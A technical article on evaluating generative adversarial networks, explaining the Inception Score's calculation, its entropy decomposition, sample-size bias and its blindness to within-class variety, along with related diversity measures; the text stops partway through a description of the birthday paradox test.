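# The Inception Score and the Trade-off Between Quality and Diversity in Generative Adversarial Networks

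## What a generative adversarial network is, and what quality and diversity mean

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that compete and so learn to produce new examples, most often images, that resemble a set of real ones. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, who force each other to improve. A generator is judged on quality, meaning whether single images look real, and on diversity, meaning whether the whole set shows the variety of the real data. The Inception Score, long one of the most widely used measures of generated images, combines both in a single number, and critics have argued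 since its introduction about what it leaves out.

Diffusion and flow-matching models, which turn noise into a picture over many small steps, have become the dominant image generators (Park, Kim and colleagues, *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, 2026). *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline of GANs to unstable training and limited scalability. Other methods now lead even at producing an image in a single step, the traditional strength of GANs. On ImageNet photographs, the non-adversarial generator of Park and colleagues has a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.19, compared with 2.18 for the GAN in *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025); lower is better. Some newer methods still use adversarial training. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026), for instance, uses it on its own to turn a slow diffusion model into a one-step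 generator.

### The training game

The generator starts from a latent vector z, a list of random numbers drawn from some simple distribution such as the normal distribution, and computes an image G(z) from it. Take a generator of handwritten digits. Its latent vector might hold 100 numbers and its image 784, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 grid. The discriminator takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that x came from the real data. Both networks train on one quantity, the value of the game:

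V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent vectors z

Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues adjusted the discriminator once for each adjustment to the generator. The generator never receives a real image. It learns about real digits only through the discriminator, which provides a signal about how to change a generated image so that D would rate it higher.

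That signal is weak at the start, when the generated digits are so poor that D(G(z)) is close to 0 and log(1 − D(G(z))) hardly changes. The original paper therefore recommends training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. At D = 0.01, the slope is about 1 in magnitude for the first expression and 100 for the second, so the generator gets a much stronger signal in the same direction.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns r(x) / (r(x) + g(x)), where r(x) is the density of real images at x and g(x) is the density of generated ones. An image that the generator produces twice as often as it occurs in reality gets 1/3. If the generator matches the real data exactly, every image gets 1/2, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training reaches this point if both networks can represent any function and the discriminator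 reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof does not apply to real training, because it depends on changing the output distribution directly, whereas real training changes the parameters of neural networks.

In practice, a GAN's generator can fail to match the distribution of the training data. "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warns of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many latent vectors to the same image.

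### Samples without a likelihood

Many generative models assign a probability to any image, so researchers can test them by computing the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to a set of real images it did not train on. A GAN also defines a probability distribution, through the share of latent vectors that lead to each image, but the network does not output the probability of a given image. Computing it for a particular scanned 7, for example, would require finding every latent vector that the generator turns into that image. Usually there are none, because the generator takes in 100 numbers and puts out 784, so its outputs fill only a thin sheet within the space of possible images.

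Goodfellow and colleagues worked around this by placing a small Gaussian bump on each generated image and using the sum of the bumps to estimate the likelihood of test images. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average log-likelihood was 225, compared with 214 for the best of three older models. They cautioned that the estimate was noisy and worked badly in high dimensions. Borji (2018) reports in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, citing Theis and colleagues, that even for patches of 6 by 6 pixels the estimate needs a very large number of samples to come close to the true value.

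Even an exact likelihood would still be a poor measure of image quality. One counterexample that Borji repeats is a model that stores its training images and replays them with slight noise. Its samples are excellent, but its likelihood on new images is poor. Conversely, a model that draws from a good generator once in a hundred times and otherwise outputs rubbish has a log-likelihood at most ln 100, or about 4.6, below that of the good generator. That difference is small compared with a log-likelihood such as 225.

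The remaining option is to look at samples, most obviously by asking people whether they can tell generated images from real ones. But Borji points out that such a test can favour a generator that covers only a small part of the data, since a person who sees one convincing digit at a time cannot notice which digits never appear.

### Quality, diversity and three faulty generators

Quality, or fidelity, is how closely individual generated images resemble real ones. Diversity is how much of the variety of the real data the generated images cover. When the data fall into classes, as images of digits do, diversity consists of between-class variety, which is how evenly the generated images spread over the classes, and within-class variety, which is how much images of the same class differ from one another.

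Mode dropping occurs when a generator omits or under-represents some kinds of real image. (A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a kind of image that is common in the real data.) For example, a digit generator might draw nine digits well but never draw a 7. Another generator might draw all ten digits equally often but give every 7 the same slant and the same plain stroke, which preserves the variety between classes but loses the variety among the 7s. When every class contains few distinct images, the fault is called within-class mode collapse. A third generator might produce marks of every slant and thickness that nobody can read. These images lack quality and arguably diversity as well, since illegible marks can differ wildly from one another without covering any of the ways in which people write digits.

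Papers use these names inconsistently. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, distinguish "inter-mode" collapse, such as missing digits, from "intra-mode" collapse, such as too few writing styles. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, separate mode collapse from mode dropping in a footnote and then use the terms interchangeably. This is partly understandable, because the line between the two faults depends on the labels. If crossed and uncrossed 7s were labelled as separate classes, a generator that drew only uncrossed 7s would be dropping a mode.

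Huang and colleagues also explain why the original game invites mode dropping. It requires the discriminator only to separate real images from generated ones. Where a single boundary does that, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past the boundary, and nothing pulls any of them towards the missing digit. Their remedy, which builds on earlier work, scores each generated image relative to a real one, so that there is in effect a boundary near every real image. They tested it on Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. With the original objective the generator produced 693 of them, and with the paired one all 1,000. (Both versions also needed penalties that keep the discriminator from reacting too sharply to small changes in an image; with a penalty on real images alone, training broke down.)

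### The trade-off

Quality and diversity conflict when a change to a generator improves one but worsens the other. Suppose 80% of the 7s a generator draws are plain and 20% are crossed. It had more plain 7s to learn from, so 95% of the plain 7s it draws are legible, compared with only 60% of the crossed ones. Overall, 88% of its 7s are legible. If it stops drawing crossed 7s, that figure rises to 95%, but its output no longer includes one of the ways people write the digit.

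In *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets*, Ben-Yosef and Weinshall (2018) call the measures of quality and diversity "typically conflicting" and show that a user can shift the balance between them after training by changing the distribution that supplies the latent vectors. Truncation, which draws these vectors from a narrower distribution than in training, shifts the balance towards quality.

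Adjusting a given generator trades quality against diversity, but a better generator can improve both. Recall measures diversity as the share of real images that fall in the region of generated ones. On ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, the GAN of Huang and colleagues has a recall of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018. The newer GAN's images are also closer to the real ones overall, with an FID of 2.09 against 4.06. Its recall is still slightly lower than that of many diffusion models, which score about 0.63.

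The right balance between quality and diversity depends on the use. An illustrator who needs one convincing 7 loses nothing if the generator can draw only plain ones. Someone who generates digits to train a machine that reads postcodes needs crossed 7s too, because they will appear on envelopes, and may accept some bad drawings to get them. Wu and colleagues warn that training a classifier on collapsed output can bias its predictions. Too many illegible marks labelled "7" would also harm the classifier.

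### Label distributions, feature vectors, entropy and divergence

Most measures of quality and diversity first pass the generated images through another neural network, usually a classifier trained on real images. For each image x, the classifier outputs a label distribution p(y|x), the probability it assigns to each class y. Given a clear image of a 7, a digit classifier might assign 0.97 to "7" and 0.03 to "1".

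Two clear 7s in very different handwriting may get the same label distribution, but the network's inner layers hold more detail. The numbers that one of these layers computes for an image form its feature vector, and the distance between two feature vectors measures how alike the images are. Real feature vectors are long, but this example uses only three numbers. If one 7 has the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and another has (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), they lie 0.1 apart and probably look much the same. A crossed 7 at (0.5, 0.1, 0.7) lies 0.5 from the first. Wu and colleagues used such distances to look for repeated faces without access to the real data. They averaged one generated face's similarity to many others, counting 1 for identical features and 0 beyond a set distance. They found that such repetition was still common in the leading GANs of the time.

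Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p(i), it is H(p) = −Σ p(i) ln p(i). It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. For ten digits, the maximum is ln 10, or 2.303. Low entropy in the label distribution for one image means that the classifier is confident about which digit it shows. High entropy in the mix of digits across a whole set means that the digits are evenly spread. A set that contains nine digits equally often and no 7s has an entropy of ln 9, or 2.197, only slightly below the maximum.

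Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) ln(p(i) / q(i))

It is 0 when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The table compares three label distributions with a reference that gives each digit a probability of 0.1.

| Image | Label distribution | Entropy | KL divergence from the even reference |
|---|---|---|---|
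| Clear 7 | 0.97 for "7", 0.03 for "1" | 0.135 | 2.168 |
| Scrawl that could be 1 or 7 | 0.5 for each | 0.693 | 1.609 |
| Mark resembling no digit in particular | 0.1 for every digit | 2.303 | 0 |

The divergence depends on the order of p and q. If p is uniform over the nine digits other than 7 and q is uniform over all ten, the divergence is ln(10/9), or about 0.105. If they are swapped, it is infinite, because the reference distribution now gives zero probability to 7, which the other distribution includes.

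Huang and colleagues measured how evenly their generators covered Stacked MNIST, using the version of the divergence that puts the generated images first. The generator that produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations had a divergence of 0.927. If it had produced those 693 equally often, the divergence would have been ln(1000/693), or 0.37, so it also heavily favoured some of the combinations it did produce. Counting modes alone can therefore mislead. In their wider comparison, a hybrid of adversarial training and score matching, a technique related to diffusion, covered all 1,000 combinations with a divergence of 1.49. The GAN StyleGAN2 missed 60 of them but came closer to the even mix, with a divergence of 0.42.

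KL divergence also helps state precisely what the adversarial game rewards. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the value of the game equals −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and generated images. This divergence is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. It is 0 only when the generator matches the real data fully, so quality and diversity do not compete in the ideal game. They conflict because networks and training are imperfect. But even the ideal game may only slightly penalize a generator for missing part of the data. If a generator never draws a 7 and is otherwise perfect, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.036, about a twentieth of its maximum, ln 2.

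## How the Inception Score is calculated

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) proposed the Inception Score because human judges were unreliable. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell generated images from real ones. The results varied with the design of the task and the workers' motivation, and changed drastically when the team pointed out mistakes, because workers then learned to spot the flaws in generated images. The Inception Score replaces the human judge with an image classifier.

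### From a set of images to one number

The classifier is Inception v3, a network trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet to sort images into 1,000 classes, such as airliners, milk cans and many separate breeds of dog. The calculation has five steps:

1. Generate a large set of images. Salimans and colleagues advised 50,000.
2. Run each image x through the classifier to get its label distribution p(y|x), a list of 1,000 probabilities that sum to 1.
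3. Average these lists, class by class, to get the average label distribution p(y).
4. For each image, compute the KL divergence of p(y|x) from p(y).
5. Average the divergences over all images and take the exponential.

In one line:

IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

Generated images are often much smaller than the photographs Inception v3 was trained on, so software first enlarges them. Lightning AI's *Inception Score* documents a version that resizes every image to 299 by 299 pixels.

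Salimans and colleagues wanted each image's label distribution to have low entropy, as a sign of a recognisable object, and the average label distribution to have high entropy, as a sign of variety. When both conditions hold, the divergence between each image's label distribution and the average is large.

Two classes are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose half the images get the label distribution (0.9, 0.1) and the other half get (0.1, 0.9). The average label distribution is (0.5, 0.5). For an image of the first kind, the divergence is

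0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

By symmetry, the other images have the same divergence, so the average is also 0.368. The score is e^0.368, or about 1.44.

Salimans and colleagues took the exponential only to make scores easier to compare, but it also lets the score be read as a number of classes. If the classifier is certain about every image and the images are spread evenly over k classes, the score is k. A score of 1.44 therefore corresponds to 1.44 equally common, perfectly recognisable classes.

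### Two entropies, and the limits of 1 and 1,000

The logarithm of the score splits into two entropies. Writing the KL divergence out in full gives

ln IS = average over x of Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x) − average over x of Σ p(y|x) ln p(y)

The part before the minus sign is the average entropy of the individual label distributions, H(y|x), with its sign reversed. In the part after it, ln p(y) is the same for every image, so averaging simply turns p(y|x) into p(y). What remains is −Σ p(y) ln p(y), the entropy H(y) of the average label distribution. Hence

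ln IS = H(y) − H(y|x) = I(x; y)

I(x; y) is the mutual information between image and label. Barratt and Sharma (2018), who give this derivation in *A Note on the Inception Score*, describe mutual information as the reduction in uncertainty about an image's class that comes from knowing the image. In the two-class example, the uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.693, before seeing the image and 0.325 after seeing the classifier's output for it, so the difference is again 0.368.

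The score's limits follow from this form. Since a KL divergence is never negative, ln IS is at least 0 and the score is at least 1. It equals 1 only when every image has the same label distribution. H(y|x) cannot fall below 0 and H(y) cannot exceed ln 1,000, so the score is at most 1,000. It reaches that maximum only when the classifier assigns each image to a single class with probability 1 and the images are spread evenly over all the classes. Barratt and Sharma found that the most common code used a version of Inception with 1,008 outputs, which raises the maximum to 1,008. With two classes the maximum is 2, as this table shows.

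| Set of images | H(y) | H(y\|x) | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 1 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 90% (0.9, 0.1), 10% (0.1, 0.9) | 0.471 | 0.325 | 1.16 |
| 50% (0.9, 0.1), 50% (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 1.44 |
| 50% (1, 0), 50% (0, 1) | 0.693 | 0 | 2 |

The formula does not use real images, so the set with the highest score need not resemble them. Barratt and Sharma illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Their real data are drawn equally often from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1, and their classifier is the best possible one for telling the curves apart. Many real values lie near 0, where even this classifier gives the two curves similar probabilities, and this lowers the real data's score. A generator that produces only enormous numbers, half negative and half positive, gets the maximum score of 2. Numbers drawn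 uniformly from −100 to 100 also score higher than the real data.

### The original test on CIFAR-10

Salimans and colleagues tested the score on generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including ships, frogs and trucks. They showed Mechanical Turk workers an even mix of real images and images from their best generator, and the workers classified 78.7% correctly. When the team kept only the 1% of generated images that did best on the Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, where guessing would give 50%. A high score thus went with more convincing images. (The score belongs to a set, so the ranking presumably used each image's own divergence from the average label distribution.)

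The evidence is modest, however. Team members could classify more than 95% of the images correctly, and they suspected that the workers were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or unmotivated. The workers' accuracy, like the result of any test on single images, is also a poor measure of diversity.

The team also removed or replaced parts of its training method and scored 50,000 images from each resulting model. The table gives the results from *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*.

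| Source of the images | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images | 11.24 |
| Full method | 8.09 |
| Ordinary instead of virtual batch normalisation | 7.54 |
| No class labels, but historical averaging added | 6.86 |
| No label smoothing | 6.83 |
| No class labels | 4.36 |
| No minibatch features | 3.87 |

Most of these techniques stabilise training. Virtual batch normalisation rescales the generator's activations using a fixed reference batch, so that each output depends less on the others in its batch. Historical averaging penalises parameters that stray from their past average. Label smoothing lowers the discriminator's target for real images from 1 to a value such as 0.9.

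Removing the minibatch features, which the team had designed to prevent collapse, lowered the score the most. An ordinary discriminator examines one image at a time, so it cannot detect that a generator keeps producing the same picture. Minibatch features measure how close each image is to the others in its batch and pass that information to the discriminator. All the models that collapsed even partially had relatively low scores, which supports using the score to detect severe collapse.

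Real images scored highest, and the team judged subjectively that the models' ranking agreed well with how their images looked. The score for real images exceeds 10 because it is calculated over ImageNet's 1,000 classes rather than CIFAR-10's ten.

Salimans and colleagues warned that the score was only a "rough guide" for models trained by an independent criterion. They wrote that optimising it directly would lead to adversarial examples, images that fool a classifier without looking right to a person. They had already tried training with a closely related objective, with less success.

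### Collapse and missing classes

If a generator produces only one image, every label distribution equals the average and every divergence is 0. The score is then exactly 1, the lowest possible value, however confident the classifier is about that image. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2017) point this out in *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* as the extreme case of mode collapse.

Some surveys nevertheless state the opposite. Iglesias, Talavera and Díaz-Álvarez (2022) write in *A survey on GANs for computer vision* that practically identical images would get a very high score as long as the classifier strongly assigns them to one class. Chakraborty, Reddy K S and colleagues (2023) similarly claim in *Ten Years of Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that extremely similar images inflate the score.

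The Inception Score depends on how far each image's label distribution is from the average over the whole set, so the classifier's confidence alone does not guarantee a high score. An image that the classifier labels with complete certainty contributes ln(1/s) to the average divergence, where s is the share of its class in the set. The contribution is 6.9 if the class makes up a thousandth of the set, 0.69 if it makes up half, and 0 if it makes up the whole set.

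*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) says more loosely that the score "might be still good" under mode collapse. This can be true when the collapse happens within classes and every class still appears.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the score on less extreme losses of classes. They set up N points, each representing a different class, with a label distribution that gave that class a probability of 1. They then dropped some of the points at random and computed the average divergence of the rest, repeating the random choice 1,000 times. In one version all classes were equally common, and in another their frequencies followed a bell curve. In both versions, the divergence generally rose with the number of classes kept.

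The result for equally common classes follows from the formula, since the score is then the number of classes left. For instance, a digit generator that never draws a 7 would score 9 instead of 10 if the classifier is certain about every digit. For unequal classes, the score "generally rose", but there are exceptions. If three classes make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the real data and the classifier is always certain, a generator that reproduces these shares scores 1.89. If it drops the largest class, the other two have equal shares and the score rises to 2, although four-fifths of the real data are now missing. The score therefore detects missing classes reliably only if the real classes are about equally common.

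Zhou and colleagues concluded that the score mainly measures diversity. Their dropping test alone could not have shown whether it also measures quality, because the label of every point in the test was certain.

The Inception Score can also drop only slightly when a generator collapses if the classifier's classes do not suit the images. *Learning to Avoid Errors in GANs by Manipulating Input Spaces* (2017) reports scores for generators trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Collapsed models scored nearly as high as working ones. Real faces scored only 3.29, so the range of scores between total collapse and real images was narrow.

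### Splits, sample size and bias

The formula assumes that p(y) is known exactly, but in practice it must be estimated from a finite sample. The usual procedure, as Barratt and Sharma describe it, divides 50,000 generated images into ten splits of 5,000. It computes a score for each split, with p(y) estimated from that split alone, and reports the mean and standard deviation of the ten scores. Ten splits is still the default in the software Lightning AI documents.

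The number of splits affects the result. The table shows some of the mean scores that *A Note on the Inception Score* gives for 50,000 images.

| Splits | Images per split | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 9.91 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 9.89 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 9.87 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 9.81 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 9.67 |
| 200 | 250 | 9.09 |

The score declines in smaller splits because small samples are, on average, less evenly spread across classes than the generator's full output, which lowers H(y). In a split of one image, the image's label distribution is also the average distribution, so the divergence is 0 and the score is 1. Suppose a generator draws two classes equally often and the classifier is certain of every label, so the true score is 2. In a split of two images, both belong to the same class half the time, giving a score of 1, and otherwise the score is 2, so the mean is 1.5. With four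 images per split, the mean is about 1.75.

Estimating p(y) takes more images when there are more classes. Suppose a perfect generator produces all 1,000 ImageNet classes equally often and the classifier is always certain. A split of 5,000 images contains five per class on average, but some classes will have two and others nine. The mean score is then about 900 instead of 1,000. With all 50,000 images in one split, it is about 990. Barratt and Sharma therefore judged 5,000 images too few to estimate p(y) for ImageNet.

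"A Note on the Inception Score" proposes computing p(y) once from the whole set of images and reporting the average divergence without the exponential. The result then doesn't depend on how a program batches the images, but it still depends on the total number of images because p(y) is estimated from a finite set.

In 2020, Chong and Forsyth, in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, proved that the score from a finite sample is too low on average, by an amount that depends on the generator. They split the logarithm of the score into its two entropies. The estimate of H(y|x) is an ordinary average over images, so it has no bias. The estimate of H(y) is the entropy of an estimated average, and because entropy is a concave function (its graph bends downwards), random errors in that average pull it down. For two classes and N images, the shortfall in ln IS is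 approximately

C / (2N · P(1 − P))

Here P is the average probability of one class, and C is the variance of that probability across images. For the generator with label distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), P is 0.5 and C is 0.16, which gives a shortfall of 0.32/N. If the labels are certain, C rises to 0.25 and the shortfall to 0.5/N. The generator with clearer images therefore has the larger shortfall, even when both are tested on the same number of images. Chong and Forsyth concluded that fixing N does not make a comparison fair.

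To correct the shortfall, which is almost proportional to 1/N, they compute the score for samples of several sizes, plot it against 1/N, fit a straight line and extend it to 1/N = 0, which corresponds to an unlimited number of images. They call the result IS∞. In the split scores above, the means for 10,000 and 5,000 images per split are 9.8927 and 9.8669. A line through them predicts 9.913 for 50,000 images, close to the measured value of 9.915, and reaches about 9.92 at 1/N = 0.

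Chong and Forsyth checked their method by predicting the score for 100,000 images from only 50,000. The predictions were accurate for BigGAN on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. To reduce noise, they also replaced random latent vectors with ones based on a Sobol sequence, whose points fill a space more evenly than random points do. Over 50 runs with 5,000 ImageNet images each, this cut the standard deviation of BigGAN's score from 2.14 to 1.64.

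The standard deviation over ten splits can mislead because all the splits come from the same trained generator, so it doesn't measure how much the score would change if the network were trained again. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) reports a record CIFAR-10 score of 8.80 for its best run, but a mean of 8.56 over ten training runs. The gap of 0.24 is about five times the difference between one split and ten in the table above. It is also larger than the differences between several CIFAR-10 results that Zhou and colleagues list from earlier papers: 8.09, 8.25, 8.42 and 8.59.

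## Why variety within a class does not change the score

Suppose a generator draws a thousand 7s in a thousand different hands, and a classifier gives every one of them the same label distribution: 0.97 for "7" and 0.03 for "1". If the generator drew just one of those 7s a thousand times instead, its Inception Score would stay exactly the same. Regrouping the formula proves this. Let v stand for a label distribution that occurs in the set, and w(v) for the share of images that have it. Then

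p(y) = Σ w(v) v(y)

ln IS = Σ w(v) KL( v ‖ p(y) )

where both sums run over the different label distributions in the set. The images enter only through the shares w(v). Overwriting every image in a group with copies of a single member leaves the shares as they were, so the average label distribution, the divergences and the score do not change either. Ben-Yosef and Weinshall count this among the score's main drawbacks, because they consider within-class variety as important as between-class variety.

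In practice, two images rarely get exactly the same label distribution, so a change in within-class variety can move the score a little. The score can even rise when variety falls. For example, a generator might produce two classes of equal size. In each class, half the images are typical and get a probability of 1 for the right class, while the other half are unusual and get 0.8 for the right class and 0.2 for the other. The score is 1.56. If the generator stops producing the unusual images, the score rises to 2.

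Here, a class means one of the classifier's classes. Inception v3 has separate classes for many breeds of dog, so a CIFAR-10 generator may score higher if it generates several breeds, even though CIFAR-10 labels them all "dog".

### Why the entropy of the images cancels out

There is a natural objection to this proof. The logarithm of the score is the mutual information between image and label, which is symmetric, so it also equals

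I(x; y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Here H(x) is the entropy of the generator's whole output, and H(x|y) is the average entropy of the images that share a label. Variety within a class is part of both, but *Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (Lesort, Stoian et al., 2018) states that the score does not account for the entropy of images within a class.

More variety within a class does not change the score, because it increases both terms by the same amount. The table shows this for a generator that draws all ten digits equally often, with a fixed number of equally likely images per digit, and a classifier that is always certain.

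| Different images per digit | H(x) | H(x\|y) | ln IS | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.908 | 4.605 | 2.303 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 11.513 | 9.210 | 2.303 | 10 |

The cancellation holds even when the classifier is uncertain of the label. The classifier computes the label distribution v from the image, so H(x) = H(v) + H(x|v). Given v, the label y provides no further information about the image, so H(x|y) = H(v|y) + H(x|v). The term H(x|v), which measures the variety among images that share a label distribution, appears in both expressions. It therefore cancels in H(x) − H(x|y), leaving H(v) − H(v|y).

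### One photograph per class

Consider a generator that stores one photograph for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and outputs them in rotation. If the classifier is certain about every photograph, the score is 1,000, the maximum. If it instead assigns 0.99 to the right class and 0.01 to one other, with the errors spread evenly, the score is still about 946. Lesort and colleagues note that such a generator would maximise the score, and Borji repeats the point in the 2021 update of his review.

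Real photographs score far lower. *A Note on the Inception Score* reports between 63 and 66 for the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, depending on the version of the network. Those figures may be too low, because the paper also reports an average entropy of 1.97 bits in the label distributions of these images, which would give a score of about 255 if the predicted classes were evenly spread. The scores of the ten splits had a standard deviation of about 8, so perhaps some splits lacked many of the classes. Even at 255, real photographs would score about a quarter as much as 1,000 stored pictures, despite their variety.

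### Copied training images

The stored photographs could come from the training set. The formula does not use the training images, so copying them does not lower the score. Barratt and Sharma warn that a generator that memorised a suitable subset of its training data would score extremely well. They ask researchers to report a separate check for copying alongside the score.

Copying and within-class collapse are different faults. A generator that reproduces all 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs has as much within-class variety as its training data, but it produces no new images.

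A common check for copying is to find the training image nearest to each generated one and compare the two by eye. Borji describes a more formal test by Meehan and colleagues, which concludes that the generator is copying if its images are closer to the training images, on average, than real images kept out of training are. He also reports that a competition to generate pictures of dogs included a penalty in its ranking, which worsened a model's FID when the average distance from its images to their nearest training images fell below a threshold.

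### Repeated faces and cars in trained networks

One stored image per class is an artificial case, but milder within-class collapse occurs in trained networks. Wu and colleagues detected it in PGGAN, StyleGAN, StyleGAN2 and BigGAN. They took feature vectors from networks that recognise individual faces or cars, and defined the distance d between two images as the angle between their feature vectors divided by π. The similarity is

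s = (e^max(0, θ − d) − 1) / (e^θ − 1)

where θ is the cut-off distance. The collapse score of a generated image is then

1 / (1 − log(average s between this image and many other generated images))

The measure is 0 if no other generated image resembles a given image and 1 if the generator produces nothing else. The average over many images ranged from 0.31 to 0.48 for the four networks, but the most repeated image of each scored between 0.56 and 0.72. The team also drew a million faces from a StyleGAN trained on celebrity faces. The 80 nearest to the most repeated face looked almost identical to it, while the neighbours of a randomly chosen face varied.

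To check the measure, Wu and colleagues assembled 18,000 different faces and made a second set by adding 1,000 copies each of three faces. They trained one StyleGAN on each set. The collapse score of the most repeated face was 0.59 without the copies and 0.81 with them, while FID barely changed, from 15.36 to 15.93. The measure therefore responds to repetition. A single score such as 0.64 is harder to interpret, because even the network trained without the copies reached 0.59, and the method uses no real images to show what is normal.

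The team did not find a cause for the collapse. It persisted when they balanced the training faces by race, gender and identity, and when they trained ten times from different starting points. Longer training reduced the average score from 0.51 to 0.43 but did not remove the problem. They also ruled out the architecture, but that conclusion seems too strong, because PGGAN's most repeated face scored about 0.1 higher than StyleGAN's at every resolution they tried.

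### Average similarity between pairs

Measuring repetition this way requires a network that recognises individuals, which exists for faces and cars but not for most of ImageNet. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, had used a more general measure of likeness, multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM). It compares brightness, contrast and structure in two images at several resolutions and returns a number that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They drew 100 random pairs of images from each class and averaged:

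within-class similarity = (1/100) Σ MS-SSIM(a, b), summed over the 100 pairs (a, b)

A low average indicates high variety. The paper includes this measure because its measure of quality, the share of generated images that Inception assigned to the intended class, ignores variety within a class, as the Inception Score does. A generator that memorised one picture per class would do very well on both.

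Odena and colleagues' generator, AC-GAN, receives a class label along with the latent vector. To cover ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, they trained 100 copies of it on ten classes each. The average similarity between images of the same class was 0.05 for real images and 0.18 for generated ones. The least varied class of real images had an average of 0.25, and 847 of the 1,000 generated classes had a lower one. Odena and colleagues took this to mean that those classes were about as varied as real data. During training, the average fell for classes that the network learned successfully and rose for one that collapsed.

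The 0.25 threshold is lenient, though. Suppose a generated class consists of only five pictures, equally frequent and as different from one another as real images are, with an average similarity of 0.05. One random pair in five then shows the same picture twice, so the expected average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the class passes. An average over pairs rises sharply when all the pictures look alike, but only slightly when there is a moderate number of exact repeats.

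Odena and colleagues admit to "abusing" MS-SSIM, which was designed to compare a compressed image with its original. They defend the choice because pairs with higher values did look more alike and real images scored as more varied than generated ones. Lesort and colleagues object that the measure does not show whether a class covers several kinds of image. For example, a set of different black cats and a set of cats of different colours may get the same average.

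In the same experiment, 74% of the classes with an average similarity of 0.25 or more had an Inception accuracy of 1% or less, while 78% of the more varied classes had an accuracy above 1%. Classes that had collapsed thus tended to look worse. Odena and colleagues read this as evidence against the idea that GANs gain quality by giving up variety. But the experiment compares classes that the networks had learned to different degrees, when average accuracy was 10.1%, compared with 81% for real images. It does not show what happens when someone adjusts a given generator.

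### The modified Inception Score

Gurumurthy, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2017), in *DeLiGAN*, tried to repair the Inception Score itself. They replaced the average label distribution with the label distribution of another image from the same class:

m-IS = exp( average over pairs (i, j) of KL( p(y|x_i) ‖ p(y|x_j) ) )

The classifier decides which images belong to the same class. The score is computed class by class and then averaged.

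This measure also uses only label distributions, so the proof at the start of this section applies to it too. If the classifier is certain about every image of a class, all the divergences are 0 and the score is 1, the minimum, even if no two images look alike. Differences in the classifier's certainty raise the score. Suppose the classifier gives every 7 a probability of 0.9 of being a "7" and 0.1 of being a "1". The modified score is 1. If half the 7s become harder to read and their probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, the score rises to 1.14. Gurumurthy and colleagues intended the score as a proxy for within-class variety and quality together, but here it improves because some of the digits got worse.

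They used it to test DeLiGAN, a GAN for small datasets that draws its latent vectors from a mixture of many Gaussians. On CIFAR-10, DeLiGAN averaged 2.28, compared with 2.15 for an ordinary GAN. DeLiGAN scored higher in seven classes and lower for cats, dogs and trucks. Given what the score responds to, it is unclear whether these differences reflect variety.

### The birthday paradox test

In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%, although there are 366 possible birthdays. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, applied the same reasoning to generators: the sooner duplicates turn up, the fewer different images there are. Their test has four steps:

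1. Draw a batch of s images from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 or so most similar pairs.
3. Inspect those pairs by eye for duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

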